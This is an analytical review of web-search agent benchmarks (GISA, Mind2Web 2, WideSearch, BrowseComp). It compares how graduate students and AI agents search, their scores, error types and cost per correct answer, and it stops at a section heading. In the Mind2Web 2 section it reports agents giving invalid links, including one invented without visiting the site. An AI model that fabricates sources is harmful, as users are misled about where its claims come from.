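Native search's 0.0% for video does not show a preference, because its tools could not process video or audio. Google's *URL context*, the documentation for the page-reading tool used in these tests, lists YouTube links and video and audio files as unsupported. The tool does support images, so the low image share needs another explanation.

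To measure the effect of this limitation, Wang and colleagues added a video tool to native search for four Gemini models.

| Model | Native search | With video tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.7% | 36.8% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | 35.6% | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20.6% | 21.6% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.0% | 37.5% | 8.5 |

The paper reports an average gain of 5.7 points, but the average from these scores is about 5.4. Flash Lite's gain is smaller than the variation between its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 8.5 points is more than six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

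For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the video tool to native search narrowed the gap with the multimodal agent from 11.1 points to 2.6, which is within the range of chance variation between runs. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with native search and the video tool (36.8%) than as a multimodal agent (32.9%). Much of native search's low score on these questions was therefore due to the missing video tool, and that part isn't evidence of how the model would choose sources if it could watch video.

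Part of the gain may come from something other than video. The researchers do not report whether the video tool changed how often the Pro models exceeded the limit on tool calls and returned no answer. Google also says its page reader cannot run in a request that uses function calling, the usual way to connect a custom tool. If this applied during the tests, the version with video may have run without the page reader or through a different setup, and the gain would not measure the effect of video alone.

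Some of the evidence does point to poor source selection. Wang and colleagues report that native search sometimes failed to use the video tool when it had one, while the multimodal agent used its own more readily. They do not say how often this happened. They also found that native search picked up irrelevant videos through ordinary Google Search, whereas the multimodal agent had a dedicated video search. Part of the remaining difference therefore again comes from the tools.

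Tests on other questions have found both problems. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) added tools one at a time and found that adding image search to text search improved accuracy, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy fell because it could not use the image search tool correctly. But models with broad knowledge and strong reasoning tended to rely on text alone, even though the questions needed visual evidence.

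Agents' training and design may encourage this reliance on text. According to *ModalSearcher* (2026), many agents that accept images use visual search mainly to identify what is in the user's picture, then continue the search in text. *ModalSearcher* trains an agent on searches that alternate between text and images, so it learns to decide at each step which to use.

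## Browser logs of graduate students set beside agents' tool calls

Zhu and colleagues logged the searches of 15 graduate students on all 373 questions of GISA, their text-only benchmark of February 2026. The students typed about half as many queries as the most accurate agent and opened about four times as many pages, although the agent's page count is probably too low. The agent got 19.30% of the answers exactly right. The students have no comparable score because their answers, once corrected, became the answer key.

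Direct comparisons of how people and agents search are rare and often rely on simulation or a single kind of task, according to *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million logged search requests. GISA includes a human search log for every question.

### The questions

Zhu and colleagues had students browse websites in ten subject areas and note whatever they became curious about, whereas many benchmark builders pick an obscure fact and write a question that leads to it. In the paper's example, a news report about martial law in South Korea leads to a request for a table of all the country's presidents, showing whether each declared martial law in office.

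The answer to such a question can be a single item (22 questions), an unordered set (50), an ordered list (48) or a table (253). The question writers ran a quick search to make sure that no web page had the complete answer. The researchers removed any question that the model DeepSeek-V3.2 could answer perfectly from memory.

Another rule favours people, because a question went back for revision if a student could not reach the information or found sources that conflicted irreconcilably. Every question in the final set is therefore one a student managed to answer, at least after corrections.

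### Queries and pages

The table gives averages per question. All four agents had their reasoning mode switched on.

| Searcher | Search queries | Pages opened or reading calls | Pages or calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.53 | 19.03 pages | 5.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7.57 | 4.63 calls | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.14 | 13.78 calls | 1.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.75 | 12.26 calls | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.16 | 4.03 calls | 1.9 |

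Zhu and colleagues conclude that people explore search results thoroughly, while models query repeatedly and read little. They base this on Claude, which was the most accurate agent but made among the fewest reading calls. GPT-5.2 made three times as many reading calls as Claude, and Qwen3-235B sent fewer queries than the students. Still, all 12 model settings they tested made fewer reading calls than the number of pages the students opened.

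The query counts are comparable because the agents' search tool accepts one query per call. The page counts are less comparable because the reading tool accepts a list of addresses. The paper describes Claude's 4.63 calls to this tool as pages, but they may cover more than 4.63 pages.

Token counts give some idea of how many pages the agents read. The reading tool processed about 133,000 tokens of input per question for Claude, or 29,000 per call, compared with 17,000 per call for GPT-5.2 and 52,000 for Seed-1.8. Pages differ in length and models split text differently, but a threefold difference suggests that some models often requested several pages at once. Claude would have read about 8 pages per question if the average page had 17,000 tokens, or 19, the same as the students, if it had 7,000. Zhu and colleagues could settle this from their records, since they had to know which addresses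 the agents visited to calculate the overlap with the students' pages.

A page visit also gives an agent less than it gives a student, who sees the page itself, with its layout and links. The agent gets only a summary, written for a goal it states in advance. Claude's summaries came to about 930 tokens per call, roughly 3% of the input. If a summary leaves out a detail, the agent has to ask again with a different goal or do without it.

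Three other differences affect the counts:

- The agents' instructions stated their limit of 30 tool calls. The paper mentions no limit for the students, who averaged 22.6 queries and page visits together. Zhu and colleagues found the limit sufficient for most tasks, but GLM-4.7 averaged 28.0 calls and must have come close to it on most questions.
- The human averages come only from searches that produced an acceptable answer, while the agents' averages include all their failures.
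- The paper does not say whether students answered questions that they had written themselves. A student who had already searched the topic would need fewer queries.

The type of answer matters too: the students in MERRIN, who needed one fact per question, opened only 2.9 pages.

### How one query follows another

Zhu and colleagues measured the overlap between successive queries by dividing the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.31 for the students and 0.22 for Claude. The researchers interpret the students' higher overlap as a sign that people refine their queries in a more targeted way.

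However, Claude had the lowest overlap of all 12 model settings. Five of the others were above the students' average, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.43. The paper also interprets the number inconsistently. By its definition, a low value means successive queries share few words, but its appendix describes Claude's low value as a sign of focused, incremental refinement "similar to human behavior".

The measure also gives longer queries lower scores for the same number of shared words. Two three-word queries with two words in common score 2/4 = 0.50, while two eight-word queries with two words in common score 2/14 = 0.14. Amani and colleagues found that agents write substantially longer queries than the two to four words typical of people, and that agents increasingly narrow their searches with words from earlier results. An agent that learns a person's name from one search and uses only that name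 in the next is refining its search, but the two queries may have no words in common.

*A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) compared agents' query sequences with published figures for people and found that agents return to earlier queries more often, probably because they get stuck in long loops. Comparing only consecutive queries misses this pattern.

### Whether agents should imitate people

Agent runs that resembled the students' searches had an average F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for runs that did not. The agent's web addresses also overlapped more with the students' on questions it solved (0.31) than on questions it failed (0.15). Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents might improve if they searched more like people, reading more deeply and refining their queries more coherently.

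Differences in question difficulty could produce the same correlation. If a question has one obvious source, a student and an agent will probably both enter a similar query, open the same page and find the right answer. On a hard question, they are more likely to open different pages, and the agent is more likely to be wrong.

The overlap figures offer some support for this explanation. The overlap between two sets of pages is at most the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger, which is 0.24 for Claude's 4.63 pages and a student's 19.03. The average overlap on solved questions was 0.31, which suggests that the students needed fewer pages than usual for those questions. That would mean the questions were easier. Claude may also have opened more pages than its number of calls indicates.

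The answer key gives an advantage to agents that visit the same pages as the student, because every reference answer had to be deducible from the pages in the student's log. If two websites disagree about a figure and the student used only one of them, an agent that relies on the other is marked wrong.

The published similarity scores count the query words and web addresses that an agent shares with a student, rather than measuring the habits that Zhu and colleagues recommend. An agent could read as many pages as a student and refine its queries just as carefully, yet score low because it used different websites.

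Across the 12 model settings, similarity to the students had little connection with accuracy. The correlation with exact match was about −0.06 for query similarity and about 0.35 for shared pages. With only 12 data points, 0.35 is too weak to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.2 resembled the students least on both measures but ranked fourth in accuracy.

To find out whether imitation helps, researchers would need to train or instruct an agent to search as the students did and compare it with an unchanged version on new questions. GISA's logs are meant partly for this kind of training.

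### How often the agents were exactly right

Claude 4.5 Sonnet with reasoning had the highest exact match score, 19.30%, or 72 of the 373 questions. Qwen3-Max was five questions behind, so the order at the top could easily be due to chance. The lowest of the 12 settings scored 9.65%. The table shows Claude's results by type of answer. When the answer is itself a table, F1 gives credit for each correct cell.

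| Answer format | Questions | Average entries per answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 22 | 1 | 63.64% | – |
| Set | 50 | 16.9 | 28.00% | 64.86% |
| List | 48 | 13.7 | 22.92% | 59.24% |
| Table | 253 | 46.0 | 13.04% | 65.17% |

Even an accurate agent would get few long tables entirely right. An agent with a 96% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the others, would complete a 46-cell table without a mistake only about 15% of the time (0.96⁴⁶). Claude's tables were much less than 96% accurate on average, but many would still be useful as drafts.

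Four commercial search products did worse, scoring between 5.63% and 9.38%. One of them, OpenAI's o4-mini deep research, got only 7.78% of answers exactly right, but its F1 on sets was 63.03%, close to Claude's. Zhu and colleagues found many formatting errors in its answers.

### What went wrong

Zhu and colleagues examined 50 of Claude's failed answers by hand and allowed each to have more than one type of error. The percentages they report correspond to 63 errors:

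| Error | Share of errors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions, such as using wrong table headers | 31.7% | 20 |
| Did not follow links within pages | 17.5% | 11 |
| Did not run a search to check conflicting information | 17.5% | 11 |
| Extracted information wrongly from a page | 15.9% | 10 |
| Wrote ineffective queries | 14.3% | 9 |
| Misunderstood the question | 3.2% | 2 |

Almost half of the errors arose during the search itself. The agents may have left links unused partly because the page summaries omitted them.

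Instruction following is the largest error category, and it affects how to interpret the 19.30%. The 50 answers had 63 errors, so at most 13 answers had more than one. If no answer had two errors of the same type, between 7 and 20 of the 50 failed only because Claude did not follow instructions. If the 50 answers are typical and these errors were purely about format, Claude would have scored between about 31% and 52% under a rule that ignored format. Some of these errors may have been more serious, such as a missing column.

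The students had much more help with the format than the agents, which had only written instructions. The students practised on five trial questions, received feedback, assembled their answers in a spreadsheet and had checkers to correct any mistakes.

### Repeated attempts

The researchers also ran Qwen3-Max up to 16 times on each of 40 randomly chosen questions. The share of questions with at least one exact answer rose from 8.90% with one attempt to 22.22% with 16. (This last figure is impossible with 40 questions, since 9 correct would be 22.5%. It matches 8 out of 36, so a few questions may be missing from the count.)

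The model could thus find some answers it usually missed. Zhu and colleagues tried picking one answer from the attempts by a vote weighted by the model's confidence. The vote's accuracy also improved with more attempts, but it was always lower than the share of questions with at least one correct attempt. At $0.27 per attempt, 16 attempts cost $4.32 per question, or about $19 for each question with at least one exact answer. A single attempt on the same questions cost about $3 per exact answer.

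### Why there is no human score

After a student submitted an answer, a checker verified it, using the student's log and further web searches if needed. If the checker found an error, such as a missing entry, the answer was revised using only information from the pages in the log. If those pages were not enough, the researchers discarded the attempt and had the question answered again. They scored the agents against the final answer.

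Scoring the students against this reference would give them 100% by construction. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that current systems fall "substantially short of human performance", for which they give no figure. (They also give the best agent's score there as 18.23%, instead of the 19.30% in the results.)

Comparing the students' first submissions with the final answers could give an estimate of human accuracy. Some of these submissions must have been wrong, or the correction procedure would have been unnecessary. A better test would give new people a sample of the questions, with the same written instructions as the agents and no corrections. Until someone does this, the 19.30% shows that the questions are hard for agents under strict scoring, but not that people would do better.

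### The cost of an exact answer

The cost per exact answer is the average cost per question divided by accuracy:

cost per exact answer = cost per question / share of exact answers

For Claude, this gives $1.37 / 0.193 ≈ $7.10. The prices are from early 2026 and leave out search fees.

| Agent | Cost per question | Exact match | Cost per exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | $0.10 | 13.40% | $0.75 |
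| Qwen3-Max | $0.27 | 17.96% | $1.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | $1.37 | 19.30% | $7.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.72 | 15.82% | $10.87 |

On all 373 questions, Seed-1.8 would cost about $37 and get 50 exactly right, while Claude would cost about $511 and get 72. Each of the 22 additional exact answers would therefore cost about $21.50, which the averages don't show.

The histogram of the students' times implies an average of roughly 16 minutes per question, including writing the answer. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each exact answer would cost $5.33 if the students were always exactly right, or $7.11 if they were right 75% of the time. The second figure is almost the same as Claude's. Seed-1.8 would be much cheaper than a student in either case.

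These figures assume that somebody can tell for free which answers are right. Suppose instead that a person checks every answer for five minutes at the same wage, which adds $1.67 per question:

- Seed-1.8: ($0.10 + $1.67) / 0.134 ≈ $13.20
- Claude: ($1.37 + $1.67) / 0.193 ≈ $15.70
- students, if always right: $5.33 + $1.67 = $7.00
- students, if right 75% of the time: $7.00 / 0.75 ≈ $9.30

The students are now cheaper than both agents, because most of the time spent checking the agents' answers goes on wrong ones. Five minutes is a guess, and probably too low for a long table. The cheapest option depends more on the cost of checking than on the price of tokens.

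### Newer scores

RUC-NLPIR, the laboratory at Renmin University of China that built GISA, runs a public leaderboard for it. Two papers from July 2026, both co-written by members of the laboratory, report results for newer systems. Neither gives an overall exact match score, so their results cannot be compared directly with Claude's 19.30%.

*WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which one agent divides a question among others, which can divide it further. With the model GLM-4.5, the system scored 62.30, compared with 55.54 for a single agent using the same model. These scores combine exact match for single items with F1 for the other formats, weighted by the number of questions. By the same formula, the February results would be about 64.3 for Claude and 65.9 for Qwen3-Max. Dividing the work raised GLM-4.5's score, but not above those of the best single agents from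 February, even though the system allowed up to 200 steps instead of 30 tool calls.

*SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores with the newer model GLM-5. The system keeps a shared record of missing facts and sends agents to find them. It reached an F1 of 76.5 on sets and 76.9 on table cells, compared with the best February scores of 64.9 and 66.9. Much of the improvement on tables probably comes from the model, since a single GLM-5 agent scored 74.8.

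However, these scores are the best of three runs for each question, which raises them. They also seem to cover only part of GISA. Some scores for single-item questions are 16.7%, or one in six, which is impossible with the 22 such questions in the full set.

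## Long tasks that require collecting many facts

Some research tasks are easy to understand but tedious, because the searcher has to find dozens or hundreds of facts and check every one. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such tasks, on which people spent an average of 18 minutes. People spent more than two hours on the tables in *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which have about thirty times as many cells as those in GISA.

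People were more accurate than 2025 agents on both benchmarks. On WideSearch, the newest agents now match one person working alone, and they finish in minutes. But agents and people working alone each get only about a fifth of the tables completely right, and the human result comes from just 20 tables.

### The tasks and the people in Mind2Web 2

Gou and colleagues collected 130 tasks that reflect everyday needs, such as choosing five pieces of furniture within a budget. Every task had to take a person at least five minutes, and at least two people tried it before it entered the benchmark. The researchers left out tasks that need video, non-English websites, or complex reasoning. Some answers change over time because they depend on current prices or hotel availability. The searcher has to give a link for each claim.

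Seven people worked on a random sample of 30 tasks, three people per task, for a total of 90 attempts. They first had to pass two practice tasks. A browser extension logged their time and the pages they visited. They could give up after 30 minutes if they still saw no way to find the answer, or after an hour if the task was too long.

On average, people spent 18 minutes on a task and visited 8 websites and 110 webpages. That is about ten seconds per page, too little time to read much. GISA's students opened only 19 pages in roughly 16 minutes. The extension probably counted every page that loaded, including result lists and the shop pages that people click through to apply a filter, so the 110 pages are hard to compare with the page visits in other studies.

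### How the scoring tree works

Most answers to these tasks are partly right, so Gou and colleagues split each task into a tree of small checks. The checks at the lowest level are yes-or-no questions scored 0 or 1, such as whether an item costs less than the limit or whether the linked page supports the claim. Each task has 34 of these questions on average.

Every higher point in the tree gets its score from the points directly below it, its "children". A child is critical if failing it makes the whole item worthless, and non-critical if the rest is still useful. For a point v in the tree, the score s(v) is:

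- 0, if any critical child scores less than 1
- the average score of the non-critical children, if all critical children score 1 and there is at least one non-critical child
- 1, if all children are critical and all score 1

The score at the top is the task's score. Partial completion is the average task score, and full success is the share of tasks that score exactly 1.

In an invented example, the task is to find three folding bicycles that each weigh under 12 kg and together cost under £2,000, with a shop link for each. The total price is a critical child of the task, and the three bicycles are non-critical children. Each bicycle has two critical children, which are its weight and whether the link confirms the details.

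| Answer | Calculation | Score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 | 1 | yes |
| One bicycle weighs 12.4 kg | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 0.67 | no |
| Only two bicycles listed | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 0.67 | no |
| One link is dead | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 0.67 | no |
| Total price is £2,050 | critical child fails | 0 | no |

Under this scoring, failing to meet a condition, leaving something out and giving a bad link all lose the same amount of credit, but giving an amount that is £50 too high loses all of it. Some tasks also have steps that depend on earlier ones. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, a searcher who finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

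A separate program for each task applies these rules and uses the model o4-mini to answer the yes-or-no questions. To test the programs, a person answered 720 of the questions by hand and disagreed with the software on 35. A developer of the programs reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to the person, 7 to the software and 1 to conflicting sources. Gou and colleagues conclude that the software is 99% reliable. The review covered only the disagreements, so it would have missed any mistakes that the person and the software shared. Still, the person made almost four times as many of the known mistakes as the software, which is striking because checking long answers is the same kind of tedious work as the tasks themselves.

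### Scores and times

The researchers collected the agents' answers between April and June 2025, with three runs per task. The table shows the human searchers and five of the ten systems. The last two columns show each score divided by the average time.

| Searcher | Partial completion | Full success | Success in at least one of three attempts | Minutes | Partial completion per minute | Full success per minute |
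|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 18.4 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 8.4 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 5.7 | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 7.4 | 0.061 | 0.024 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.155 | 0.070 |
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.11 | under 1 | over 0.26 | over 0.06 |

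Gou and colleagues report that OpenAI Deep Research reached 50–70% of human performance in half the time. Its full success rate was 52% of the human rate, and its partial completion was 68% of the human level.

Its failed answers were also worse than the people's failed answers. Since a full success scores 1, the average score of the other answers is:

(partial completion − full success) / (1 − full success)

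On the tasks they failed, people had still completed 54% of the work on average, compared with 36% for OpenAI's agent.

The people did 30 of the 120 tasks in the private test set, while the agents' scores cover all 120. Random selection of the 30 tasks could easily make the agent's success rate on them up to about 14 points higher or lower than on the full set. That is about half of the 26-point gap, so the selection probably doesn't explain the people's lead.

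The times are less certain. Gou and colleagues used the time a product displayed when there was one, and timed Perplexity's and Google's deep research agents by hand on the 30 tasks. They have no page counts for the agents, so they compare effort only by time.

### Why score per minute can mislead

OpenAI's agent earned about 50% more partial credit and about 14% more full successes per minute than people did. ChatGPT Search scored much higher than both on this measure because it answers in under a minute. But it completed only 6% of the tasks, so its speed is of little use to someone who needs a correct answer.

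The rate also suggests that an agent could use its spare time to improve its score. Three runs of OpenAI's agent take about 25 minutes, and at least one of the three was fully correct on 40% of the tasks, while one person got 54% in 18 minutes.

A minute of waiting for an agent is not the same as a minute of work, either. Suppose that somebody checks every answer and spends c minutes on each. If waiting counts as much as working, the time per fully correct answer is:

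- person: (18.4 + c) / 0.54
- OpenAI's agent: (8.4 + c) / 0.28

The person needs less time if checking takes more than about 2.4 minutes. If the user can do something else while the agent runs, only the checking time counts, and the agent's figure falls to c / 0.28. The agent then saves time unless checking takes more than about 20 minutes.

### People break conditions and agents leave things out

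Annotators labelled the errors in one randomly chosen human answer per task and in answers from five of the agents. People's most common error was breaking a condition stated in the task. One person who had to find datasets from US universities included one from the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada. In a task about news articles with several subtle conditions, every person who tried it overlooked something, while most agents did better. OpenAI Deep Research broke conditions less often than people did.

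Agents broke conditions too, but they also left out parts of the answer, which the human searchers did not. ChatGPT Search listed Nobel Prize winners for 2004 to 2014 when the task asked for 2004 to 2024. Hugging Face's open-source agent often gave up, in many cases because it had called its tools incorrectly.

Many of the agents' links were invalid, while the human searchers invented none. Hugging Face's agent invented an Amazon link without visiting Amazon. OpenAI's Operator, which clicks through websites in a browser, opened the right page for one task but then gave an address that differed from the page's actual address by a few words.

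Gou and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it has an invalid link or a claim that its source does not support. OpenAI Deep Research hallucinated in 23% of its answers (7 of 30), and the other four agents did so in at least half of theirs. The definition also covers misreading a correct page, which people did too. One person, for example, wrote the architect Liu Jiakun's surname as "Lia". Because the researchers calculate the rate only for agents, it overstates the contrast between agents and people.

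OpenAI's agent also seems to have failed repeatedly on the same tasks, while many of the human failures were slips that the next person did not repeat. At least one of three attempts succeeded on 83% of tasks for people and 40% for the agent. If each attempt had the same chance of success on every task, these figures would have been 90% (1 − 0.46³) and 63% (1 − 0.72³). Some of this difference is to be expected, since the three human attempts came from three different people and the agent's from one system.

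### Newer scores on Mind2Web 2

Developers can submit answers to the 120 private tasks for scoring, according to the project's website, OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2 Overview*. The newest results are in Wizwand's *Web Navigation on Mind2Web 2*, a third-party list from May 2026. Quest-35B ranks first with 30.7, followed by Quest-30B with 28.6 and OpenAI's deep research agent with 28.

Wizwand calls the measure a "navigation score" without defining it. The score for OpenAI's agent matches the 28% of tasks it fully solved in 2025, so the list probably shows full success and reuses the old result. If so, Quest-35B fully solved only about three more of the 120 tasks than OpenAI's agent had a year earlier, and its success rate was still far below people's 54%. The list has no scores for the commercial agents of 2026, so it is little help in comparing the best current systems with people.

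### Filling in the tables of WideSearch

WideSearch tasks require finding every item that fits a description, whereas a Mind2Web 2 task might require only three or five. Wong and colleagues at ByteDance turned real user queries into 200 tables to fill in, half in English and half in Chinese. One table must list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct version has 533 rows and 2,665 cells. The average table has about 1,470 cells, and the Chinese tables are about twice as large as the English ones.

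The researchers discarded any question that a model could answer completely from memory. They also discarded questions that a person finished in less than ten minutes or with fewer than ten pages. This selection affects comparisons of time, because the benchmark contains only tasks that are long for people.

Wong and colleagues count a table as complete only if every entry is right. They also give partial credit using F1 scores for rows and, as in GISA, for cells. The scoring software agreed with human checkers about 98% of the time. That is good enough for cell scores, but errors affect complete-table scores more, because one wrong verdict or one mistake in the reference table can fail a perfect table.

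### One person alone and several together

Ten people each filled in two tables on their own and got 4 of the 20 completely right (20%). The 95% Wilson interval is about 8% to 42%, and the real uncertainty is larger because there were only ten people. The participants had no time limit and could use any tool, including AI assistants, so the 20% doesn't measure how well people search without AI.

The paper does not report these ten people's times. The average of 2.33 hours per table comes from a different test, in which 30 people worked on 100 tables and consulted an average of 44.1 different pages for each. Two people filled in each table independently, and Wong and colleagues kept only the more accurate person's data. If careful people take longer, a typical attempt would take less than 2.33 hours. The best available estimate is therefore that one person working alone completes 20% of tables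 and spends a little over two hours on each, but the two numbers come from different people under different rules.

Wong and colleagues write that several people who cross-check one another can reach a success rate of nearly 100%, given enough time. They seem to be describing how several annotators made the reference tables by repeatedly searching and correcting, rather than a separate test. As with GISA, people who help write the answer key will agree with it. The claim is still plausible, since a second person can catch slips, as the repeated attempts in Mind2Web 2 suggest. But the paper does not report how many people or hours it takes to get from 20% to nearly 100%.

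### Complete tables, rows and cells

Most agents in the August 2025 paper completed between 1% and 5% of the tables. The best system, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3, completed 5.1%, or about 10 of the 200 tables. In the conference version of the paper, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 7% for the best system.

The size of the human lead depends heavily on the measure used. The table compares one person with the best agent on each measure in the August 2025 results.

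| Measure | One person | Best agent | Person's score divided by agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tables | 20.0% | 5.1% (o3) | 3.9 |
| Row F1 | 69.2% | 38.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 1.8 |
| Cell F1 | 82.4% | 62.2% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 1.3 |

People got entire tables right four times as often as agents, but were only about a third better at filling in individual cells. As with GISA's long tables, small error rates add up. If mistakes were spread at random, a searcher would need to get 99.93% of cells right to have an even chance of completing an average English table, which has 939 cells, without a mistake.

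The ten people's mistakes clustered in some tables, perhaps because people missed whole groups of rows. If the mistakes had been spread at random, with 82.4% of cells correct, they would never have completed a large table without a mistake, but they completed four of 20. The other 16 had an average cell F1 of about 78% ((82.4 − 20) / 0.8).

The choice of measure depends on how the table will be used. Complete-table success is right for a list of every clinical trial for a drug, because the list may be useless if one trial is missing. Cell F1 is closer to what a prospective student needs from an overview of master's programmes, since the student can accept a few gaps.

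### Where the agents of 2025 fell short

The agents' recall was much lower than their precision, so they left out more than they got wrong. Wong and colleagues traced this to poor planning and a lack of persistence. Agents often failed to split a question into searches that covered all of it. When a search returned nothing useful, they tended to answer with what they had instead of rewording the search. Mind2Web 2 reported similar omissions.

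The agents also opened fewer pages than people did. WideSearch's page-reading tool accepts one address per call, so its calls are easier to compare with page visits than GISA's are. The team of o3 agents made 16.3 of these calls per table, the most of any setup, and Claude Sonnet 4 working alone made 3.4. People consulted 44.1 different pages per table.

Dividing the work among several agents raised row and cell F1 scores by 2 to 7 points for all seven models tested, but complete-table success barely changed.

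Wong and colleagues also gave the model Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts at each table. The best attempt for each table averaged a cell F1 close to 80%, but the model completed fewer than 20% of the tables even once. People achieved about the same results with a single attempt. The model could find most of the individual facts, but it rarely got all of them into one table.

Some of the low scores were due to formatting rather than searching, because a response scored zero if the software could not read it as a table with the right columns. The researchers dropped deep research products from the test because these often wrote long reports with several tables instead of the single table requested.

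### Newer agents on WideSearch

Agents have improved a great deal since August 2025. *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) reports that a team of agents reached a cell F1 of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast.

The newest results that include complete tables come from OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026). OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, ran the benchmark in August 2026 with different models and search engines. *Fetch-then-Explore* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives row scores from the same month for an agent that saves pages and searches them again later. In October, *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for an agent to access the web.

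| Searcher | Tested by | Tables | Complete tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 2025 | Wong and colleagues | 20 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenRouter | 100 | 21.0% | – | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenRouter | 100 | 22.0% | – | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, other search engine | OpenRouter | 200 | 16.5% | – | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Liu and colleagues | 200 | – | 51.4% | 72.2% |
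| GPT-5.6 Luna, search and browser | Kim and colleagues | 100 | – | – | 66.0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models matched one person on both complete tables and individual cells. OpenRouter gave them only the excerpts in the search results, so agents that can also read full pages may do better.

This comparison is too rough to establish an exact tie. The human scores come from 20 tables, and OpenRouter does not say which 100 of the 200 tables it used for its best results. If it used the English ones, its tables were smaller on average than those in the full set. On all 200, its best setup completed 16.5%. The questions have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

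The same model can score very differently in different setups. GPT-5.6 Luna had a cell F1 of 83.4% in OpenRouter's test but 66.0% in Kim and colleagues' test, which used a different sample of tables, different tools and a lower reasoning setting. In OpenRouter's test, changing only the search engine from Perplexity to Exa lowered Luna's score to 78.0%. This gap is larger than the difference between the best agents and the person.

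People may still score higher than agents on whole rows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's row score of 51.4%, the best of three runs, is well below the person's 69.2%, but nobody has published row scores for the GPT-5.6 results in OpenRouter's test. A high cell score does not guarantee a high row score. On *Ko-WideSearch*, a similar Korean benchmark from June 2026, agents could reach a cell F1 of 92.8% but a row F1 of only 53.7%. They usually found the right set of items but got a value wrong somewhere in the row, most often in free-text cells. The agents of 2025 had more trouble finding all the items.

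The largest difference is now in time and cost. In OpenRouter's test, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.3 minutes per table, about one-sixtieth of the 2.33 hours that people needed, although OpenRouter's "generation time" may leave out some of the waiting for search results. Sol cost $0.83 per table and Luna cost $0.17. Dividing by the share of complete tables gives about $3.95 and $0.77 per complete table. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, a person would cost about $47 per table, or $233 per complete table at a success rate of 20%.

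These prices again leave out the cost of checking. At ten seconds per cell, checking an average table would take about four hours, longer than people needed to fill one in. A user could therefore save almost the entire cost if a table with 84% of the cells right is good enough, but much less if the table must be complete.

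## Hard text questions where agents solve more than people, and the part memory plays

A WideSearch table requires a great many facts, most of them easy to find. Each of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, instead has one short answer that is very hard to find but easy to check. The best agents of 2026 answer more than 90% correctly. People, who could give up only after searching for at least two hours, solved about 30%.

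Memory accounts for some of the agents' lead. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu took away the search tools, and one model still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on recent, obscure facts. Every agent scored much lower on these, but 8 of the 11 still solved more than people did. The human result is somewhat uncertain because the researchers don't report how many people took the test or how many questions they tried.

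### Current scores on BrowseComp

A BrowseComp question typically describes its answer through several clues. In one, the answer is a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other things. Many institutions fit each clue, so the searcher has to find the one that fits them all. A searcher who already has the right institution in mind only needs to check it against the clues.

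Three models score above 90% in the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from September 2026. R&D World (2026) collected Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5 from its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The other scores come from two websites that track developers' results, Steel and LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*.

| System | Date | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | June 2026 | 93.3% |
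| GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents in parallel | July 2026 | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 92.1% |
| LongCat-2.5 | November 2026 | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | June 2026 | 88.0% |

With 1,266 questions, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so the order of most of these systems could be due to chance. The systems also ran with different tools and limits.

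BrowseComp scores have risen fast. In December 2025, Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* called 59.2% a "high" result for its new research agent. Scores now have little room left to improve, and some developers have switched to other tests. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) omits BrowseComp and uses a different search test, WANDR.

### The human test

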